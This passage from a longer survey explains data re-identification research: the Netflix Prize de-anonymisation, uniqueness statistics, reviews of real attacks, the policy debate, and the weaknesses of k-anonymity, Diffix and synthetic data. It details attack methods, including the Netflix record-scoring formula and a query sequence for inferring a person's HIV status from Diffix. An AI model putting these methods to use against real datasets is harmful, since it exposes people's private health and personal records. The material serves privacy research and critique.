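On 2 October 2006, less than two months after the *Times* article, Netflix published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 of its subscribers. It offered $1 million to the first team to improve its film recommendations by a set amount. The file listed each rating with the film, the number of stars from one to five, the date and a code for the subscriber.

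Netflix told contestants on its website that the data contained no customer information that needed to be kept private. It said that even if you knew all your own ratings and their dates, "you probably couldn't identify them ...", because it had released less than a tenth of its data and had altered some of what it released.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, disputed this within two weeks. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), the later version of their paper, explains the method in full.

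Sweeney had matched a few standard details exactly. Exact matching wouldn't work with film ratings, because hundreds of people may have given the same film the same rating, and an attacker's information may be partly wrong. But people's lists of films differ so much that most subscribers had no one else in the file whose list overlapped with theirs by more than half.

Suppose an attacker knows some films that a colleague has rated, and roughly what she thought of them and when. The attacker gives every record in the file a score:

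Score = Σ w(i) × ( e^(−|r − r′|/1.5) + e^(−|d − d′|/30) )

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For each film, r and d are the rating and date (in days) the attacker believes are right, and r′ and d′ are those in the record. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus signs and absolute values, but the method doesn't work without them.) The weight w(i) is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so films with fewer ratings count for more. A film rated by 100 people gets two and a half times the weight of one rated by 100,000.

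The formula also tolerates errors. The bracket equals 2 if the rating and date are both exactly right, and is still about 1.14 if the rating is one star off and the date is two weeks off. A film missing from the record adds nothing to the score, but it doesn't rule the record out.

Some record will always have the highest score, even if the colleague isn't in the file. So the attacker takes the gap between the best and second-best scores and divides it by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is 1.5 or less, the attacker concludes there is no match. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this rule by running the method on a subscriber, deleting that subscriber's record and running it again. With enough information about the subscriber, the method usually found the record before the deletion and correctly reported no match afterwards.

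They then measured how much an attacker needs to know to pick out a record that is in the file:

| What the attacker knows | Share of records identified |
|---|---|
| Ratings of 8 films (2 may be completely wrong), with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| Ratings of 2 films, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| Ratings of 8 films outside the 500 most-rated (2 may be wrong), no dates | 84% |

When two films weren't enough to single out one record, they still narrowed the search from 480,189 records to the equivalent of about eight. The last row's restriction to less popular films excludes few people, since 90 percent of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

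Ohm gives the same percentages but says that the attacker needs six films for the 99 and 84 percent figures, whereas in the paper the attacker has eight, of which six are right. This hardly matters, because six correct films should be easier to work with if no wrong ones are mixed in. But Ohm also warns readers not to list their six favourite obscure films at a dinner party unless they want everyone at the table to know every film they have rated on Netflix. That is misleading, because the guest would have to be in the file, which covered at most about an eighth of Netflix's subscribers. The host would have around a 10 percent chance of finding a randomly chosen subscriber's ratings, and only if the host also knew how many stars the guest had given each film.

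The percentages also come from simulations, in which Narayanan and Shmatikov took facts from the records themselves and added errors. The results therefore show how distinctive the records are, but not how much a real attacker would know. To try the method with real outside information, they used the public ratings of about 50 people on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where users often give their real names. They kept the sample small because the site's terms restricted automated copying.

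Two of the 50 each matched a Netflix record very strongly. For one, the best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best, and for the other, 15. For nearly everyone else, the gap was at most 2. One match rested mainly on the ratings and the other mainly on the dates. Unlike Arnold's match, neither was confirmed, but gaps this large are very unlikely to arise by chance.

One of the two had rated films on Netflix that he hadn't rated publicly, including *Fahrenheit 9/11*, *Jesus of Nazareth* and two works with gay themes. The researchers used these to guess his politics and religion. A film rating is weak evidence of either, so the guesses are much less certain than the match. But he had chosen which ratings to make public, and the Netflix file exposed the rest. The exposure is also hard to undo. If he discusses the same films under a new pseudonym, someone could use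 the file to trace the pseudonym back to him.

Netflix had altered the data only slightly. The researchers obtained the real rating histories of two acquaintances and found both in the file. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one of them, and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have given more protection but made the data less useful for improving recommendations, which was the purpose of the contest.

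Some commentators thought two matches were not many. The editor of KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, wrote that the method seemed "far from revealing anonymity of all Netflix Prize users". Wired's *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* (2007) took the attack more seriously but also stressed that the researchers hadn't identified everyone in the file. Both were right about this, and the paper itself calls the IMDb test a proof of concept. However, even if all 50 people had been Netflix subscribers, only about six would be expected to appear in the file, so 2 out of 50 isn't the method's success rate.

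Despite the paper, Netflix announced a second contest when it awarded the prize in September 2009. This time it planned to release customers' ages, sex and postcodes as well as their film choices. Late that year, some customers filed a class action alleging that the first release had broken state and federal privacy laws, and the Federal Trade Commission became involved. In March 2010 Netflix settled the suit and cancelled the second contest.

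### What the demonstrations could establish

Khaled El Emam, a specialist in de-identifying health data, objected that Ohm had drawn broad conclusions from badly anonymised data. Ohm replied that the people responsible were hardly amateurs. Employees with doctorates had overseen AOL's release, and Netflix had boasted about altering its data. He thought the flaws looked obvious only in hindsight.

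El Emam's objection fits the GIC file well. GIC had left in full birth dates and postcodes, and federal statisticians had been discussing the danger of such combinations since the 1970s. The objection fits Netflix less well, because there was no short list of risky fields to fix. Making a few fields less precise doesn't help much when each record lists hundreds of films or places. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, wrote that their central idea was at least 60 years old, but that earlier research had focused on demographic details.

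Each release came with an explicit or implied promise that people in the data couldn't be identified, and identifying one person was enough to prove it false. Weld was famous and Arnold had searched for her own surname, but nobody had said that the protection excluded such people. Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that the data holder, rather than its critics, should bear the burden of proof on whether the records can be linked to individuals.

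The demonstrations are much less informative about how often an attack would succeed. Sweeney chose a man whose hospital stay had been on television, and the *Times* reporters could choose anyone in the AOL file. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not know how many of their 50 IMDb users were in the Netflix data. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose targets without regard to how easy those people were to identify.

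## Uniqueness studies and reviews of actual attacks

The demonstrations did not show how many ordinary people an attacker could find in an anonymised file. Some researchers have tried to estimate this by calculating what percentage of people have a unique combination of details, and they usually get large percentages. Others have counted the people that attackers actually identified, and their results range from almost none of the records to 90 percent.

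### How many people are unique

The best-known uniqueness figure is Sweeney's estimate that 87 percent of Americans are likely to be unique by birth date, sex and five-digit postcode. She had no list of Americans' birth dates, so in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* she used 1990 census tables, which gave the number of people in each age group in each postcode. She compared this number with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. Ages 19 to 24, for example, cover six years, which makes 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If a postcode had 4,380 people or fewer in that age group, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise she counted none.

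This rule can overcount or undercount unique people. It overcounts because if 4,380 people's birthdays fall at random, many will coincide, and only about 37 percent of the people will be unique. It undercounts in places such as the postcode of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, which had 4,666 residents in this age group. The rule counts none of them as unique, although about 34 percent would have been. Overcounting probably matters more, because most Americans lived in postcodes below the thresholds.

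Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, allowed for people sharing a birth date by chance, using the same calculation that Barth-Jones later used for Weld. Across all postcodes, he found that 61 percent of Americans were unique in 1990 and 63 percent in 2000. He couldn't explain why Sweeney had found 87 percent, because he lacked details of her method. He suspected the way the 1990 census had tabulated ages, but her all-or-nothing rule seems a likelier cause.

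The table gives Golle's results for 2000. Sex is known in every case.

| Birth details known | Unique within postcode | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Removing the day of birth therefore protects most people from an attacker who knows only these details. But people who aren't unique may still have little protection. With the full date of birth and the county, 43.6 percent of Americans are in a group of five or fewer. Older people are the most exposed, because uniqueness rises quickly after age 50.

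Records of people's movements are far more distinctive. In their Princeton CITP paper, Narayanan and Felten describe a 2013 study of mobility data by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. Four randomly chosen points, each a place and a time, singled out 95 percent of the people in the data, and two points singled out more than half. Making the places and times less precise had little effect.

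*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* tested whether people are harder to single out in a larger population, using data on up to a million people. The share of people who are unique falls as the population grows, but more and more slowly. A straight line extended from the curve's slope at one million therefore stays below the real curve and gives a minimum. For a country of 20 million, at least 73 percent of people would be unique with four points and at least 90 percent with five. The calculation assumes that people move independently of one another, which isn't quite true of families.

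### Estimating uniqueness from a sample

Data holders reasonably replied to the census calculations that most released files cover only some of the population. Suppose a health insurer publishes records for 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California, and an employer finds exactly one that matches an employee's birth date, sex, postcode and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer can answer that the employee may be one of the 99,000 customers it left out, and the record may belong to someone else with the same details.

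Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out how believable that answer is. They used the sample to estimate how common each value is (such as each birth year or postcode) and how strongly each pair of details goes together. A statistical tool called a Gaussian copula combines these estimates into a probability p that a random person has a particular full set of details. This works even for a set that appears only once in the sample. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares the set is

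(1 − p)^(n−1)

An attacker may be right even if someone does share it, since a guess between two people is right half the time. Allowing for this, the chance that a match is correct is

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

For Weld, the first formula gives 58 percent and the second 77 percent. If the hospital file had also listed his five children, the match would have been 99.8 percent likely to be right.

Rocher and his co-authors tested the method on 210 populations that they built from census and survey data, where they could count the unique people directly. From a 1 percent sample, their estimates of the share of people who were unique were off by about 4 percentage points on average. When the method rated a person more than 95 percent likely to be unique, it was wrong about 7 percent of the time. The insurer's answer is therefore often weak, and an attacker can use the method to calculate how weak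 it is for a particular person.

"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" is most often quoted for its result that 15 demographic details would make 99.98 percent of people unique. The paper's summary applies this to Americans, but the analysis covers Massachusetts. The figure is also an extrapolation, since none of the 210 test populations was more than about 96 percent unique. The exact figure hardly matters, because uniqueness rises so fast with each added detail. A bigger problem for an attacker is that they must know all 15 details about the target, and every one must match the file.

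The same three researchers later studied how an attacker's success rate changes as the number of people grows. In exact matching, the average success rate is the number of distinct combinations divided by the number of people. If ten people have six distinct combinations between them, the attacker will be right 60 percent of the time. The rate falls as more people are added, because newcomers increasingly share a combination that someone already has. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) describes this decline with a formula that has two parameters. One is the amount of information in the details (their entropy), and the other depends on how many rare combinations there are.

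Researchers can use this formula to predict the results of a large test from a small one. If an attack is right 99 percent of the time among 100 people and 80 percent among 1,000, the formula predicts about 21 percent among 10,000. For crowds ten times larger than the test, the researchers' predictions were typically off by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the kind of attack. Identifying people by their writing style worked well in small groups but became much less accurate beyond 100 to 1,000 people. Face recognition lost accuracy much more slowly. The researchers forecast that one system could pick out 62 percent of people from a single photograph among everyone on Earth. But that forecast is based on a test with a million faces, and the world's population is more than seven thousand times larger. Their predictions were already typically off by 23 to 33 points for crowds a thousand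 times larger than the test.

The scaling law makes small experiments more useful, though it assumes the target is among the people being searched. Rocher and colleagues also warn against treating a low average success rate as proof of safety. An attack that is right 5 percent of the time may still identify some unusual people every time.

### From a unique record to a name

Barth-Jones (2020) points out that being unique in a released sample isn't enough for a certain match, because someone else in the population may share the same details. An attacker also has to know the person's details from another source, and they have to agree with a file that may contain errors or date from a different year. Unless she knows that the person is in the file, she risks naming a stranger. Narayanan and Felten, who think anonymisation fails, accept that uniqueness and re-identification are different. They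 describe the uniqueness of people's movements as a scientific fact about human behaviour, while the share of people whom someone can re-identify depends on which other data a particular attacker has.

Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who publish their DNA. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013), 579 of the volunteers had given their postcode, birth date and sex, and the team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42 percent. That is a smaller share than Golle's 63 percent, even though the team had all three details. The project confirmed that 97 percent of the names were right, allowing for nicknames and similar variations. Some of the 241 had also left their names in documents they uploaded, and a critic writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) argued that including them inflated the result. The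 critic also criticised press reports for confusing the accuracy of the names with the share of volunteers identified.

Uniqueness can also understate the danger, because an attacker may not need certainty. If two patients fit the known details and one record mentions a condition with visible symptoms, anyone who has met the target can probably tell which record is the target's.

### Attacks that people carried out

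El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, searched three research databases and found 14 attacks, six on health data. Eleven of the 14 reports gave enough information to calculate a success rate. On average, the attackers re-identified 26 percent of the records (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 48 percent). For health data, the average was 34 percent (interval 0 to 74 percent).

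The intervals are wide because the attacks had so little in common. These are eight of the eleven:

| Data attacked | Re-identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois cancer registry | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| US health data (2006) | 79% of 550 | 79% |
| US data without direct identifiers (2001) | 75% of 11,000 | 75% |
| Netflix ratings | 2 of 50 | 4% |
| US data without identifying information (2007) | 2,400 of 4.4 million | 0.05% |
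| US hospital records meeting Safe Harbor (2010) | 2 of 15,000 | 0.013% |
| Massachusetts GIC file | 1 of 135,000 | under 0.001% |
| AOL searches | 1 of 657,000 | under 0.001% |

The 26 percent is almost exactly the simple average of the eleven percentages, so the attack on 20 cancer records counts as much as the one on 4.4 million. Across all the records combined, the attackers re-identified about 0.2 percent. Neither number measures any patient's risk. Sweeney was looking for one man in the GIC file and found him, yet the review counts the other 134,999 records as failures. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers only wanted to prove a point, while others wanted as many names as possible.

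The review also pushed the average up by leaving out attacks that re-identified nobody. Researchers probably publish fewer of their failures, and may not attack a dataset that looks well protected. Some do publish disappointing results. For example, *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* describes an attempt to match photographs to DNA records and reports that the average risk is low in practice.

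Successful attacks can stay hidden too. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find his borrowers in a cancer registry. Someone who did this would be unlikely to publish it. A hospital that tests its own data and finds it badly protected may also prefer not to disclose the result. Narayanan and Felten add that academic reviewers regularly reject re-identification papers because the attack is too simple, so the published literature tends to leave out the attacks that a criminal would find easiest.

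El Emam's team calculated that it would take 23 unpublished attacks with a 10 percent success rate to pull the average significantly below 26 percent, or 65 with a 30 percent success rate to push it significantly above. They thought it plausible that enough such studies existed to shift the average in either direction, so neither side can rely on it.

### Tests on data that met a standard

El Emam and colleagues put more weight on the finding that only two of the 14 attacks were on data anonymised to an existing standard, and that both had little success. In their view, the other 12 showed only that attackers can re-identify badly anonymised data.

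In one of the two, researchers compared a sample of UK census records with a household survey and found 219 unique matches. With help from the statistics office, which held the names, they confirmed eight. In the other, a test commissioned by the US health department, a team including Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky compared about 15,000 hospital records that met HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard with a marketing database of 30,000 people. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* reports 20 suspected matches, of which two were right, or 0.013 percent of the patients. That rate fits reasonably well with the estimate that 0.04 percent of Americans are unique on the basic details Safe Harbor leaves in, which would be six people in 15,000.

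This is good evidence that someone with a marketing list can re-identify very few people in Safe Harbor data. An attacker without the patients' names also couldn't easily have told the two correct matches from the 18 wrong ones. But the test involved only one hospital file and one kind of attacker. Even for that attack, two successes are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.05 percent. Researchers still rely on the test, and *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 review, cites the same figure.

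The UK's statistics office commissioned a harder test of two household surveys, each covering less than 1 percent of the population. Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016) played an intruder who knew that a certain person had taken part and searched for free and paid public information about them. For the Labour Force Survey, 6 of 50 suspected matches were right when the team relied on the web, and 14 of 50 were right with commercial data. Most of the matches were still wrong, but buying data more than doubled the success rate without any change to the survey.

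Sweeney and her colleagues gave the attacker a different advantage, which was news of why someone had gone to hospital. In Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, they repeated her Washington State study with hospital records from Maine and Vermont. Some officials had argued that Washington was unusually exposed because it gave patients' ages in months. The team again used local news stories, and counted a re-identification if exactly one record fitted the story:

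| State | People named in the news | Matched in the state's file | Matched after Safe Harbor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 244 | 69 (28.3%) | 8 (3.2%) |
| Vermont | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (10.6%) |

Safe Harbor helped, since it removed 61 of Maine's 69 matches. But 3.2 percent is still about 250 times the rate in the health department's test. Kwok and Lafky's team divided their matches by every patient in the file, while Yoo's team divided theirs by the number of people they had read about. Dividing Maine's eight remaining matches by all 105,808 records in its file would give 0.008 percent, which would be misleading because nobody tried to find the other patients. The 3.2 percent is more relevant to someone whose neighbours know about her accident, although people whose accidents reach the newspapers may have records that are easier to spot than most.

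In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues used demographic and other details to correctly re-identify about 25 percent of the records in a subset of another Safe Harbor dataset, from an environmental health study. So 0.013 percent can't be a general success rate for re-identifying data that meets the standard.

The division between properly and badly anonymised data is also weak because the review applied HIPAA's standards to every dataset, including those unrelated to health. It noted that Netflix's file would have failed Safe Harbor because it contained dates. But removing the dates would not have made the file safe, since Narayanan and Shmatikov had identified 84 percent of the records without using any dates.

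### The argument over what the attacks prove

Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and El Emam (2011) wrote the pamphlet *Dispelling the Myths Surrounding De-identification* for people who were losing faith in anonymisation. They called the fear of re-identification "greatly overblown" and compared anonymisation to locking the front door, which doesn't stop every burglar but is still worth doing. They worried that the fear would lead hospitals to stop sharing data for research, or to stop anonymising it. They argued that most people who receive or find a file have neither the skill nor the motive to attack it.

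This is a sensible defence of anonymisation as a way to lower risk, but it is more confident than El Emam's review of the same year, which called the evidence "insufficient to draw conclusions" about whether the methods work. El Emam founded Privacy Analytics, which sells anonymisation services, so he had a financial interest in the question. The original review didn't mention this interest, which El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later disclosed in *Correction*.

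In 2014 Cavoukian and Daniel Castro, of a Washington think tank, published a report whose title ended with "De-identification Does Work". They calculated that the Netflix researchers had re-identified only two of 480,189 users, or 0.0004 percent, but the researchers had looked for only about 50 people. In their paper, a reply to the report, Narayanan and Felten compared the calculation to seeing a video of someone hacking a car's security system and deciding not to worry because only one car in a million had been hacked.

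Their broader objection was that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Auxiliary information tends to grow more complete each year, and preventing one kind of attack doesn't rule out others. New York City had recently released records of about 173 million taxi trips, with the drivers' and cabs' identities replaced by codes. The city had used a simple formula that was known to be insecure, and someone soon worked out the identities. A better formula would have stopped that attack, but nobody knew whether the trips themselves could have been used to identify people.

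The two sides also disagreed about a dataset that El Emam's team had prepared for the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million contest to predict patients' future health from their insurance claims. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes how the team anonymised the claims of 113,000 patients and estimated that an attacker could correctly re-identify 0.84 percent of them. The team assumed that the attacker wouldn't know the order of events, such as whether a heart attack came before a broken arm. The organisers asked Narayanan to attack the data. He assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and estimated that up to 12.5 percent of patients could be re-identified, about fifteen times the team's estimate.

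Each estimate is informative about the attacker it assumes, and the difference between the estimates shows how much the order of events matters. Narayanan and Felten therefore went too far in concluding that estimating such probabilities is "a fundamentally meaningless exercise". Narayanan thought the team had done the best job anyone could, and noted that large public databases for attacking the claims didn't seem to exist. Cavoukian and Castro's mistake was to give 0.84 percent as the probability of re-identifying an individual without stating the assumption about the attacker.

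Narayanan and Felten also overstated how much better auxiliary information helps an attacker. They claimed that making this information more specific has an "equal and opposite impact" to making the released data less precise. But if a file lists only the month and year of birth, knowing the exact day doesn't help. The attacker has to know something else that is in the file, so a file with few fields can stay fairly safe while one with hundreds may not.

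The two sides disagreed less on this point than it seemed. Cavoukian and Castro conceded that there was no known standard for anonymising location histories, and that holders of very detailed data might have to restrict it to researchers who signed strict legal agreements. Narayanan and Felten replied that most of the interesting data is now this detailed. The average customer in the file Netflix released had rated 213 films. Hospital data can be simple or detailed, depending on what the holder releases. Maine's file had 99 fields for every visit.

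## Improved anonymisation methods and how they fared

Computer scientists responded to the early re-identifications by designing stricter methods. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed the best known of these, k-anonymity, in 1998. A file is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Someone who knows a patient's quasi-identifiers then can't narrow the search to fewer than k records. To make a file k-anonymous, the data holder generalises values until most records match enough others, then deletes the rest.

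Ohm's invented hospital has six black patients as well as Forest, Hilary and the other four white ones. After he reduces birth dates to years and postcodes to 021*, the twelve patients fall into these groups:

| Released details | Patients | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Black, male, 1965 | 2 | Short of breath, chest pain |
| Black, female, 1965 | 2 | Painful eye, wheezing |
| Black, female, 1964 | 2 | Aching joints, chest pain |
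| White, male, 1964 | 3 | Short of breath, aching joints, fever |
| White, male, 1967 | 2 | Vomiting, back pain |
| White, female, 1965 | 1 | Hypertension |

Hilary is alone in the last group, so the table fails even k = 2. Merging the birth years wouldn't help, because she is the only white woman of any age. The hospital would have to delete her record or remove the race column. Without that column she joins the two black women born in 1965, and no group has fewer than two people.

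The table fails k = 2 only if race counts as a quasi-identifier. The administrator in Ohm's example lists name, birth date, sex and postcode as identifying, but not race. The released table therefore passes k = 2 under that list, yet Hilary is as exposed as before to anyone who knows she is white. So k-anonymity protects people only from attackers whose knowledge is limited to the columns the data holder listed as identifying.

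### Groups that share a secret

A group can also meet the size requirement and still reveal what its members have in common. If both white men born in 1967 had complained of back pain, their group would satisfy k = 2, but a neighbour of either man could learn his complaint without knowing which record was his.

l-diversity, introduced in 2006, requires each group to contain a variety of sensitive values. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, used a version based on entropy. If p(s) is the share of a group with condition s, the group must satisfy

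−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l

The left side equals log l when a group has l equally common conditions. A group of four with one case of AIDS, one of heart disease and two viral infections scores log 2.83, so it passes l = 2 but fails l = 3. A group of four cancer patients scores zero and fails both.

The l-diversity formula doesn't reflect what the conditions are. A group whose members have flu, fever or a cold counts as diverse, but anyone can see that they probably have a virus. The formula also doesn't reflect how common a condition is in the file as a whole. Suppose 1 percent of the patients in a file have HIV, but half of one group does. The group meets the requirement for l = 2, yet an attacker who places someone in it can raise the estimated chance that she has HIV from 1 percent to 50 percent.

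t-closeness, from 2007, addresses this by requiring the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole file. Setting t to zero would stop an attacker learning anything from a person's group. But the file would then show no relationship between patients' ages or postcodes and their illnesses, which is often what researchers want to study.

Looser settings also made the data much coarser. In a census file that Ganta and colleagues anonymised with k = 10, the average person was in a group of 45. Adding l-diversity with l = 5 raised this to about 450, and t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to nearly 1,300.

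### Combining two releases

All three definitions apply to one file at a time. Ganta and colleagues illustrated the danger with the example of Alice, a 28-year-old who has been to two hospitals in the same city. Each hospital publishes its own anonymised records. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode, and that she visited both hospitals. The conditions in her group are AIDS, heart disease and viral infections at the first hospital, and AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer at the second. AIDS is the only condition on both lists, so the employer learns that Alice has it, even though the first file satisfies k = 4 and the second k = 6.

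To measure how often this would work, they took two census databases and drew two overlapping samples from each, with 5,000 people in common. They anonymised the samples separately and treated occupation as the secret. With k = 5, comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in the first database and about 60 percent in the second. It narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for more than 60 percent in the first and about 95 percent in the second. l-diversity and t-closeness reduced the damage but left many people exposed.

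The attacker in this experiment knew who was in both samples and could always find the right group. Each person's occupation was also identical in both, whereas two hospitals might record the same illness differently, which would mislead an attacker. Larger values of k made the attack less effective. Ganta and colleagues didn't call their result a flaw in the three methods, since nobody had designed them for repeated releases. But a hospital can't know everything that other hospitals will publish about its patients. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining k-anonymity*, notes that Sweeney's 2002 paper had listed attacks that link one compliant release to another.

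### The edX students

Defenders of anonymisation could still say that attackers had succeeded mainly against badly anonymised data. They could also treat every column as a quasi-identifier, which avoided the problem of choosing which columns qualify. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) challenged both positions.

The attack on the second argument, called downcoding, exploits the fact that good anonymisation software tries not to hide more than necessary. In this example the software has made a table of four people 2-anonymous:

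| Person | Old | Rich | Old (released) | Rich (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Hidden | Hidden |
| 2 | No | No | Hidden | Hidden |
| 3 | Yes | No | Hidden | No |
| 4 | No | No | Hidden | No |

If persons 3 and 4 had both been old, the software could have left that value in, because their records would have matched anyway. It hid the value, so one of them must be old and the other not. By the same reasoning, one of persons 1 and 2 is old and one is rich. The only thing a reader can't work out is whether the same person is both.

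Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, downcoding recovers a large share of what any such software hides, without auxiliary information. This refutes the claim that k-anonymity always protects people if every column is treated as a quasi-identifier. The proof doesn't show that ordinary files are at risk, because Cohen constructed the data for it and didn't test real software. None of the free packages Cohen listed is known to guarantee that it hides as little as possible.

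The other attack used real data that Harvard and MIT had published, the records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, edX. Professors with expertise in privacy and statistics oversaw the release, and the universities' lawyers advised on the federal law that protects student records. The team chose k = 5, following Department of Education guidance that gives 3 as the absolute minimum.

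The team checked each course separately, using students' sex, birth year, country and number of forum posts in that course. It also checked the combination of courses each student had taken. But it didn't check all these details together, and 7.1 percent of students were unique on the full set. Some students hadn't reported their sex or birth year, so a record that looked unique might have matched an incomplete one. Allowing for this, 9,125 students, or 1.9 percent, were still unique. The combination of courses alone was enough to single out 245 students, probably because the team deleted some records after checking those combinations.

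The team also left course certificates off its list of quasi-identifiers, even though edX was working with LinkedIn at the time to let people display them on their profiles. Cohen bought a month's LinkedIn subscription for $119.95, searched by hand for 135 students who were especially easy to single out, and found three. The edX file showed that each had failed to complete a course. Cohen estimated that the matches were 90 to 95 percent likely to be right, but couldn't confirm them because the university's ethics board had ruled out contacting the students. After Cohen reported the first match, Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted one.

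Three out of 135 is a low success rate, especially for students chosen because they were easy targets. Cohen's estimate of the number of students exposed to this kind of attack is also modest, at 333, or about 2 percent of those who had earned a certificate. But the case is a counterexample to the argument that experts who follow the rules know what an attacker can look up.

### Diffix

Some companies stopped releasing files and let analysts query the data instead. Aircloak and researchers at a Max Planck Institute built Diffix, a commercial system that allowed unlimited queries and added less noise than differential privacy usually requires. Its makers said it met the European Union's standard for anonymous data, under which nobody can single out a person, link their records or infer facts about them. They also said that the French data protection authority had found that it offered "GDPR-level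 anonymization" and that the certification firm TÜViT had approved it.

Diffix refuses questions that cover only a few people. For any other question, it adds two random numbers to the answer for each condition, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first depends only on the wording of the condition, so it is the same every time and an analyst can't remove it by repeating the question and averaging the answers. The second also depends on which people match the question. According to *Diffix-Birch* (2018), a description of the system by its designers, the second number defends against attacks that compare two overlapping groups, as the 1979 tracker did.

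Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, used the second number to find out who was in a group. Suppose Bob is the only 37-year-old man in his postcode, and an attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many men in the postcode don't have HIV, then asks the same about the men there who aren't 37. If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so the two groups are identical. If he doesn't, he is in the first group only.

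The attacker then adds a redundant condition to both questions, such as one that rules out a different postcode, and subtracts one answer from the other. If the groups are identical, the noise from the redundant condition is identical too and cancels out. The attacker repeats this with about ten different redundant conditions. Bob has HIV if the difference between the answers stays nearly constant, and doesn't if it varies more.

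Gadotti and colleagues built their own copy of Diffix from the published design and tried the attack on four datasets. They correctly inferred the secret for 87 to 97 percent of randomly chosen people, with a median of 304 questions per person. A shorter version needed at most 32 questions and was correct about 92 percent of the time, but it could be used on only 55 percent of people. In one dataset they replaced the secrets with coin tosses, and the attack did about as well, so it wasn't just predicting likely values. However, the attacker in the main test already knew a lot about each person, from 6 facts in the phone data to 40 in one of the census files.

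Aircloak had already responded to an earlier version of the attack, accepting that it existed but saying that real data rarely met the necessary conditions. The later version checks for those conditions before making a guess. In October 2018 other researchers published two more attacks. One, by Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, used the reconstruction method that Nissim had helped to invent in 2003. Aircloak restricted the system's functions to block the attack.

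### Synthetic data

Another approach is to release artificial records instead of real ones. A computer model learns the patterns in the real data and generates artificial records that fit them. This looks safer than anonymisation because none of the records belongs to a real person. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) judged that the risks from the synthetic files released by then "seem relatively small".

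Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested this on Texas hospital records and census data. Their attacker knew a person's full record and tried to work out whether it was among the 1,000 records used to train the model. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data has HIV. The attacker trained models on similar data, some with the target's record and some without, and learned to tell their output apart. The researchers scored protection from 0, if the attacker did as well as with the real data, to 1, if the synthetic data gave the attacker no advantage.

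Five people chosen at random scored close to 1. Five chosen because they were unusual, such as patients with very high bills, scored much lower, and one scored below 0.005 with one type of model. The models had kept enough of the real data's patterns to reveal that these people were in it.

They then compared synthetic data with ordinary anonymisation, using a procedure from NHS England with k = 10. The ordinary method deleted rare records, so two of the five unusual patients were well protected, but the other three scored 0.3 or less against at least one attack. With synthetic data, those three scored at least 0.48, but one of the other two fell from 1.0 to 0.62. Synthetic data was also less useful for training software to predict patients' risk of death. The software was right 72.2 percent of the time when trained on the real records, 70.5 percent with the anonymised records and 68.0 percent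 with the synthetic ones.

Adding differential privacy improved protection further. But in the first tests, with epsilon set at 0.1, two unusual patients scored below 0.1 when differential privacy should have guaranteed them at least 0.89. The software had read the minimum and maximum of each column from the real data, so one very large bill could still expose a patient. Stadler and colleagues fixed this by estimating the ranges from other records, which restored most of the protection but made some averages useless. In synthetic data without differential privacy, the average accommodation charge was off by about $215,000 with estimated ranges and $9,000 with exact ones. So synthetic data protected some patients better, but it had the same conflict between privacy and accuracy as the older methods, and it was harder to predict who would be exposed.

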